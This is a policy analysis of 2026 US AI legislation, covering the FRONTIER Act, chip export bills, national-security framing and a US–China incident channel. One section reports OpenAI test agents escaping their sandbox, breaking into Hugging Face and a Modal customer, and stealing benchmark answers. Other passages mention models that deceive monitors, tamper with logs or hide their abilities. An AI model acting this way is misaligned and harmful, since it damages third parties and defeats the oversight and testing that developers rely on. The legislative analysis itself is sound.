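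A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The draft also covered research funding, school curricula and job training. The sponsors divided it by jurisdiction because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House Science Committee approved eleven of the resulting bills in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

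The rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23 with two more members of each party. The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and to the Science Committee for the parts within that committee's jurisdiction, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, each with its own duties as well as those of the tiers below it.

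| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
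| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety measures continually |

Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, said in a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill covers only the "handful of companies" with the most powerful models. That is probably true, but some of them could avoid most of its duties. A company counts as large only if it passes both the revenue and the spending test, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on training but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to write a framework or hire an auditor. Commerce could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, so the bill would not cover a dangerous model trained with fewer operations than the bill specifies.

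The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given help with a chemical, biological, nuclear, radiological or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
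- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A large developer's framework would have to explain how the company tests for these risks, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and protects the model's weights. Commerce would set minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment.

### Incidents, audits and verifiers

A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to Commerce. These incidents include theft of model weights, loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Unlike the Pentagon program in the House defense bill, this duty would cover models that a company uses only internally. Large developers would also send Commerce a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

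The annual audit would check whether a company had followed its own framework, so it could pass by following a weak framework that met Commerce's minimum. For the largest developers, the verifier would judge whether the framework and the safeguards were good enough.

If a verifier concluded that a company's monitoring would miss a model that tampered with its own logs, the verifier would send its report to Commerce and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit it first. The company would have 14 days to say how it would respond, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on that response. Commerce would receive the company's full reply within 30 days of the report. The bill would penalize a company for failing to reply but not for rejecting the advice, although Commerce might require corrective action by regulation.

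Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far on frontier AI risks. He argues that licensing verifiers is more flexible than putting technical standards into law, because methods will change.

But that flexibility depends on a vague standard. A verifier must decide whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, and there is no agreed method for doing so.

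The developer would also pay the verifier. Commerce could revoke the license of a verifier that lost its independence or approved models with inadequate safeguards. But injured people could sue a licensed verifier only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so the risk of losing the license would be the main check on careless work.

Each violation of the reporting, audit or verification rules could cost up to $1 million per day. The US attorney general could sue, as could state attorneys general who had opted in to receive reports, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). A large developer could not legally build or operate a frontier model without a current registration, but the fine for breaking this rule would be only $10,000 a day.

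### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. CAISI has no such power under its voluntary testing agreements. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and people who willfully defied one could face up to 10 years in prison.

The Secretary could start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. He would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip both if the danger were too urgent. The company could apply for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of receiving the application. He could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it.

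These procedures would address several complaints about the June 2026 letter to Anthropic. The Secretary would have to state the danger, describe any available fix, set criteria for lifting the order and show the company his evidence. He would have three days to notify the commerce and judiciary committees of both chambers.

Court review would still come late. Courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until a final order replaced it. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a provisional order of the same length would also have ended before a judge could review it on other grounds.

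The bill would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might not have prevented the June letter, because Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that foreign military-intelligence users would get the models. A later Secretary could give the same reason and argue that the limit did not apply. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

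### Preemption in section 9(b)

Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate the use of AI, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases. The July bill dropped the June draft's three-year limit, so the restriction would have no end date.

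The block would cover more companies than the federal duties would. Section 9 defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no computing threshold. A company whose model fell just short of 10^26 operations would have no duties under the federal bill, and a state could not require it to report a dangerous incident. The word "new" is also unclear, because the bill does not specify whether a state could keep enforcing a frontier law it had already passed.

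In an outline released on November 19, Trahan proposed replacing the block with floor preemption, which overrides state laws weaker than the federal bill but leaves stricter ones in place, Broadband Breakfast reported. She had not released the bill text by the end of the month. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to build new models with little human involvement. Politico also reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him.

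A federal floor requires someone to decide which law is stricter. Suppose a state gave companies 15 days to report an incident but applied the rule to developers far below the federal threshold. The state law would have a weaker deadline than the federal one but cover more developers. Courts or Commerce would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or provision by provision.

According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, wants one standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. A federal floor would not give him that unless states chose not to add stricter rules. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC argued at the same event that Congress should match the strongest state protections, which would leave states less reason to go further. The floor removes much of the benefit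 industry would have received in return for audits and penalties.

### Why the bill moved separately

It is unclear whether anyone tried to attach the FRONTIER Act to a defense bill. The negotiations are private, and a refused request might leave no public record. The sponsors introduced the bill one day after the House passed its defense bill, too late to offer the finished text as a House floor amendment. In September, Obernolte described a different plan. He hoped for a hearing in November and then a December floor vote on a single bill combining the pieces of the June draft. Lau and colleagues' account of the language that lawmakers wanted in the final defense text includes the chip bills but not the FRONTIER Act.

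The sponsors also wrote the bill for the commerce committees. Many of its definitions refer to "interstate or foreign commerce", and its studies and notices go to Senate Commerce and House Energy and Commerce. As a rider to the defense bill, it would still have needed those committees' consent, and probably that of House Science and both Judiciary Committees. It would also have brought preemption back into the defense bill a year after negotiators had kept it out.

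Even a stand-alone bill could lead to a dispute with other committees. Section 8's limit on presidential action would restrict some uses of the export-control laws, which are under the jurisdiction of the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees. The House did not refer any part of the bill to Foreign Affairs.

### The chip bills

Lawmakers considered including four bills on chip technology in the final defense text. House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking have jurisdiction over export controls, and Senate Banking's chairman, Tim Scott, approved three of the bills on December 3. The table describes those three, based mainly on Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

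| Bill | Companies affected | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) | Nvidia and other makers of AI chips | Blocks sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell models, and aims to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely in overseas data centers |
| Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) | Exporters of advanced AI chips | Orders Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips sent abroad |
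| MATCH Act (S. 4281 and H.R. 8170) | Makers of chipmaking tools, including ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan | Tightens limits on tool sales to China, after a period of negotiation with allies |

The AI OVERWATCH Act would impose a duty directly on sellers. The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to impose one on exporters. The MATCH Act would reach furthest abroad, because the administration would have to apply American controls to foreign companies if negotiations failed to produce matching rules.

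None of the three would make a frontier developer test a model or report an incident. A developer that also rents out computing power could face new limits on its Chinese customers.

The fourth bill, the BLADE Act (S. 5252), was among the drafts that lawmakers circulated in November, according to Lau and colleagues. Scott's reported approval did not cover it.

Lau and colleagues say the November draft of the AI OVERWATCH Act would impose a permanent ban, while Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months. The negotiators may have shortened it, but its length will be uncertain until they release the text.

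### Supporters and opponents of the chip bills

Speaker Mike Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on Senate Banking, backed all three bills that Scott approved. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, championed the AI OVERWATCH Act, and Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, supported its remote-access provisions.

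Nvidia was the best-known opponent, but it had less influence by late 2026. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after a scandal over his relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied its directors. Lau and colleagues report that his return added momentum to the chip bills.

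Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically possible. But in the week of Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud customers to use its location-tracking software. That weakened the technical objection, though tracking some customers' chips does not show that a legal requirement would work for every chip.

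The equipment makers won a concession in the MATCH Act. An earlier version would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. They would now need American permission to do so. ASML expected China to provide about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue.

Trump had allowed case-by-case sales to China of the H200, a chip one generation older than Blackwell, but had repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, so the AI OVERWATCH Act's limit on sales fits his stated position fairly well. Commerce had also issued a rule in November to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. As with the outbound-investment limits, Congress would partly be writing existing policy into law.

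### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

On July 14, the Senate fell ten votes short of the 60 it needed to begin debate on its defense bill. The House passed its own bill on July 22 by 219 to 206.

In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House-passed bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's text. The negotiators therefore had no version that the full Senate had amended and passed. That made the committee leaders more important, since they could approve additions without a separate Senate vote on each.

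A provision could still be dropped even if it was in both drafts. Both included measures to let the military repair more of its own equipment, but House Armed Services Committee Chairman Mike Rogers doubted that major reforms would reach the final bill, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

On December 4, Eastland reported that negotiators could release the final text within days. Scott's approval made it likely that the text would include the chip bills, but both chambers still had to pass it and Trump had to sign it. The White House often seeks changes during the closed negotiation, but the three bills had come through with few changes.

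### After the November election

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. They take control in January 2027, so the outgoing Republican majority will finish the fiscal 2027 defense bill. If the chip provisions fail, they will have supporters among the new committee leaders. Senate Democrats have also promised to investigate chip exports and Nvidia.

The election matters more for the FRONTIER Act, which will expire with the old Congress unless both chambers pass it first. Its sponsors have only a few weeks. Trahan's rewrite could become the starting point for a new bill in a House that her party controls. Democrats will chair the commerce committees, so the committees' consent may be easier to get.

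Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, will also have more influence after his election as House Democratic caucus chair. He opposes a federal ceiling on state rules and is drafting his own bill on testing and audits. The AI Kill Switch Act, which he introduced with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a powerful AI system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill, which is before the House Homeland Security Committee, could conflict with the FRONTIER Act, which would let only the Commerce Secretary impose emergency restrictions over catastrophic risks.

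A Democratic majority cannot pass either bill on its own, so Obernolte's support still matters. Senate Democrats would need four Republican votes to end debate. Overriding a Trump veto would take at least 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Trump has asked Congress for a light national standard, which would be hard to reconcile with a floor that let stricter state laws survive.

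### Foreign adversaries and developers' own conduct

The two measures may have taken different paths because Congress more readily uses a defense bill to restrict dealings with a foreign adversary than to regulate American developers' conduct at home. The bans on Huawei equipment and DeepSeek fit this explanation, as do the outbound-investment limits. Chip controls also use an existing licensing system with an agency, staff and penalties. States do not run export licensing, so the chip bills avoid a fight over preemption.

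But targeting a foreign country has not been enough to get a measure passed. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House got Congress to drop a measure from the fiscal 2026 bill that would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. The ZTE penalty in 2018 and the first outbound-investment proposal in 2023 also failed, although both concerned China. The national-security argument for chip controls was much the same in 2025 and 2026, so Nvidia's weaker position, a limit closer to Trump's own policy and Scott's consent better explain why the later bills advanced.

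The FRONTIER Act cannot settle the other half of the explanation, because there is no public evidence that negotiators considered and rejected it, and because it differs from the chip bills in too many ways. To pass it, Congress would have to create a licensing system for verifiers, decide what happens to state laws and give Commerce a new emergency power. Any of these could hold the bill back even if members had no general objection to regulating developers in a defense bill.

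The fiscal 2028 defense bill, which Congress will begin writing in 2027, could provide a better test of this explanation. A sponsor could offer an amendment containing only the duty to report critical safety incidents, without the verifiers, emergency orders or preemption. If the leaders of both commerce committees agreed to it and the negotiators still dropped it, the explanation would have much stronger support.

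## What a national-security framing covers and leaves out

The chip bills advanced in late 2026 partly because they restrict dealings with a foreign adversary. A sponsor who wants the same advantage for a rule on frontier developers must describe the danger in terms of enemies, weapons and secrets. That description affects what the rule requires, whom it protects and who sees the results.

If users learn to bypass the safeguards on a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, a consumer-protection rule might require the developer to warn customers, repair the safeguards and pay for any damage. A national-security rule is more likely to control who can get the model, as Commerce's June 2026 order against Anthropic did, and could leave the safeguards unrepaired for everyone who still has access.

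### Harms

The table covers seven harms and is current as of early December 2026. It separates national-security measures in force from proposals, because Congress has passed few of the proposals. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced one of these proposals, the American AI Security Act, in November.

| Harm | National-security measures in force | National-security proposals | State laws and general federal measures |
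|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Voluntary tests by CAISI | Mandatory tests (Romney bill, American AI Security Act) | California's 2025 frontier law; FRONTIER Act (pending) |
| Cyberattack | Voluntary review before release; export letters to single companies | Mandatory tests, as above | The same two, and laws against hacking |
| Theft of model weights | Planned security terms for Pentagon contractors; voluntary NSA guidance | Warnings from the NSA to companies that supply the government | FRONTIER Act (pending) |
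| Loss of human control | None that binds developers | Hawley–Blumenthal bill; AI Kill Switch Act | California's 2025 law; FRONTIER Act (pending) |
| Harm to consumers and children | None | Removal from national-security systems of models that generate abusive images | State consumer and child-safety laws; Take It Down Act |
| Discrimination | None that binds developers | Civil-liberties tests in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Civil-rights laws |
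| Jobs | None | Labor-market tests in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill | General bills on workers |

National-security measures cover weapons, cyberattack and theft best, though mostly through voluntary arrangements. Of the measures in force, only the export letter has put a direct duty on a frontier developer. Theft of model weights fits the national-security framing most closely, because the thief may be a foreign intelligence service and the victim is a company that wants the government's help.

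Where these measures touch on consumer protection or civil rights, they usually protect the government or limit its own conduct. Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek from its systems, but the public can still use it. Biden's memorandum on AI in the national-security agencies, which Trump has since replaced, dealt with civil rights only in the agencies' own use of AI. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would go further by having the Energy Department test models for effects on jobs and civil liberties, though the department, which runs nuclear weapons laboratories, has no obvious expertise in either subject.

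People who suffer these harms therefore depend on the states and on general federal laws. Civil-rights law already bars employers from discriminating, whatever software they use to choose applicants. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will press for laws on workers' welfare and civil rights as well as frontier safety, but adds that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

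### Safeguards

The framing also affects how outsiders can check a developer or challenge an official.

| Safeguard | National-security measures | State laws and general bills |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | None requires one | California requires one; the FRONTIER Act would |
| Outside audit | Government testing by agreement; a voluntary White House accord | California has a framework for independent audits; the FRONTIER Act would require them |
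| Public incident reports | None; a 2024 Senate bill proposed a voluntary public database | California requires reports to the state; the FRONTIER Act would require reports to Commerce |
| Whistleblower protection | Existing defense law protects employees of Pentagon contractors | California protects some frontier developers' employees; a 2025 Senate bill would protect AI workers nationally |
| Appeal | No ordinary court review of export orders; court review of supply-chain exclusions | The FRONTIER Act would provide a hearing, then court review |

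According to AI Central's blog post *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026 that created the first state framework for independent AI auditing.

Public incident reports are scarce under either approach. California's law sends reports to the state's emergency-services office, and the public gets only anonymized summaries. Officials have a fair reason for caution, since a detailed report of a new way around a model's safeguards could help attackers. This is a weaker reason to withhold a safety plan, because a company can publish it with the sensitive passages blacked out.

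Defense whistleblower law protects employees who tell Congress or certain officials about a substantial danger to public health or safety. An engineer at a laboratory with no Pentagon contract would have to rely on other laws.

Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The deadline would limit delays but wouldn't protect a developer from a mistaken finding, because if the NSA finished on time, release would generally depend on carrying out its recommendations.

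### The case for a narrow focus

Supporters of a narrow focus can point out that the government has secret knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers, but nothing comparable about whether a hiring tool is unfair. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews.

Security harms also draw wider agreement. Three security bills have sponsors from both parties (Gottheimer and Lawler, Lieu and Moran, and Schiff and Banks). By contrast, the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, which addressed discrimination. But none of the three bills has become law, so lawmakers who agree that a harm is grave may not agree to regulate developers to prevent it.

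A third argument is that these harms are the most severe. An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, and nobody could undo that, whereas a court can order an employer to stop using a biased tool and compensate the people it rejected. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) compares frontier AI with civilian nuclear power, aviation and hazardous life-science research, which he calls "security-critical" sectors. He would require developers to write a "national security case" before deploying a model and to notify a government agency of incidents afterward. The agency would then help revise the developer's safety and security procedures.

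His comparison also shows that a security justification need not lead to secrecy. Civilian agencies regulate nuclear power and aviation in the United States, and the public can read many of their incident reports.

Putting the gravest harms first takes lawmakers' time away from other harms, but it does little else to weaken protection against them as long as states remain free to deal with those harms. A narrow federal law that also displaces state rules weakens that protection much more. Whether a national-security bill preempts state rules therefore matters as much as which harms it covers.

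### Criticism of the framing

The word *safety* can lose its meaning when officials measure safety by the US lead over China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), an academic paper, argues that equating AI leadership with national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". This framing treats policy choices with several reasonable answers as questions of national survival. The paper finds the same framing in OpenAI's and Google's responses to the administration's request for ideas on AI policy.

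Officials have since made statements that fit this account. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But the same administration cited security when it forced two Anthropic models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to limit a third. Security arguments can therefore support restrictions as well as prevent them, and in 2026 officials used such arguments mainly for restrictions they could impose and lift at their own discretion.

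Another criticism concerns that discretion. Hoefer warns that private decisions about single companies can accumulate until they work like a rule, before anyone has deliberately designed one. Companies and the public then have no draft to comment on. EFF makes a related objection to leaving limits on surveillance to private bargaining between the military and its suppliers.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes the weakening of AI risk thresholds as a self-fulfilling prophecy that damages national security. The concern is that an agency rushing to match a rival may accept a system it would otherwise have rejected. This criticism is about the military's own use of AI.

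Critics can also object that many security measures, such as the Pentagon's planned terms under section 1513 and the NSA's guidance, protect the model from enemies but do little to prevent it from harming the public. These measures have some value for the public, since a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards.

### Loss of control after the 2026 break-ins

Loss of human control seems hardest to describe as a national-security problem, because it may involve no foreign enemy and no malicious user. Yet lawmakers and officials treated it as one before 2026, in Biden's 2023 order, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the instructions to the Pentagon's steering committee on advanced AI.

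The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested how officials would respond to a real case. OpenAI was running two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased successor, on a test that asks AI agents to turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals, which is standard practice when measuring a model's maximum capability. According to AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box*, the models found an unknown flaw in the internal service that supplied them with software, and moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face probably held the answers to the test, broke into its servers and took them.

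Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before it knew that it came from an OpenAI test. Reuters reported that OpenAI's models also compromised a customer of Modal, a second company.

Members of Congress responded within days. According to Henrys in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had already proposed mandatory NSA testing before release and cited the break-in as the reason for it. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would amend the Homeland Security Act and apply when a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend.

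Under the bill, the largest developers would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence. Developers would also have to report certain incidents and preserve evidence, and they could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an order. The bill would cover only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, so a laboratory with no large commercial product could escape these duties even if its test agents hacked into a hospital.

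The executive branch did less at first. A White House official said that Michael Kratsios, Trump's top technology adviser, had received a briefing on the incident and was monitoring it. Public accounts from that month describe no order to OpenAI like the letter that had shut down Anthropic's models in June, although OpenAI's models had actually broken into another company. Export law may explain the difference. Commerce could treat foreign customers' use of Fable 5 as an export, but a model's escape from a test on its developer's own machines is much harder to describe as one.

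Hacking law doesn't fit well either. Federal law generally punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, but OpenAI had not told its models to attack Hugging Face. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that experts and policymakers want AI companies to face consequences but that existing law may not provide a clear answer.

In October Trump created a task force under Clayton called the Super Intelligence Force, after the administration's preferred term for AI. It is to examine how companies report AI-related hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better using its existing powers. It has 120 days to report, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which relays Reuters' account. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that the government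 has not stated any role for the group in enforcing the companies' voluntary White House accord.

Later proposals mostly treated the problem as one of cyber defense or government purchasing:

- In October senators from both parties proposed reporting requirements for the Pentagon's large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.
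- In November House Republicans proposed a board at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. It would have no power to regulate, and nobody would face liability because of its findings (ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*).
- On November 30 CISA warned that malicious actors were using AI agents against federal agencies. It advised organizations to patch their systems, restrict access and practice their response, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*.

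CISA's warning was about hackers who use AI, and its advice was for the organizations they target. The advice would also help an organization resist an escaped agent, but it did not cover how developers contain their own models.

Testing before release would not necessarily have prevented the July break-in, because the models escaped during a test. Under the American AI Security Act, introduced four months later, models would be examined for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. MeriTalk's account of the bill does not mention loss of control. Ortega's proposal covers incidents after deployment, so it might not apply to the unreleased model. Warner's plan could help if the NSA supervised the testing environment as well as the model.

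Some analysts doubt that "loss of control" is the right diagnosis. AI Central reports that Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", and adds that the main proposals would not regulate how developers isolate dangerous tests. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about a rogue AI steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) blames OpenAI's choices, including turning off safeguards, and calls for enforceable standards in place of voluntary practice.

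These criticisms support a fairly specific rule on how laboratories run hazardous tests, similar to those for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought containment language for the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

A national-security framing can therefore cover some cases of loss of control. Lawmakers readily treated it as a security matter when an AI agent broke into someone else's computers, but that case also involved a victim, a crime and an agency with relevant duties. If a model had instead hidden its abilities from testers or altered its own logs inside the company, nobody outside would have noticed, and no federal law in force would have required the developer to report it.

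### The US–China channel on AI incidents

The United States and China have also slowly begun to treat loss of control as a shared security problem. When American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until April 2026, when Anthropic's announcement of Mythos alarmed officials in both capitals.

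In September, before Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian article, reports this from Bessent's remarks to journalists. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but the governments agreed to set up a channel. By November 11 Bessent was describing the dialogue as under way. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

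Neither government has published the threshold for an alert, and experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differ on what it should be. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. As of November 17, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

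Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in no written statement. It would place no duty on a commercial developer because it is about armed forces.

The channel's usefulness depends on domestic law. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. In early December the United States had no such federal requirement for frontier developers, so American officials could warn Beijing only about incidents that companies disclosed, victims reported, states passed on or intelligence agencies discovered.
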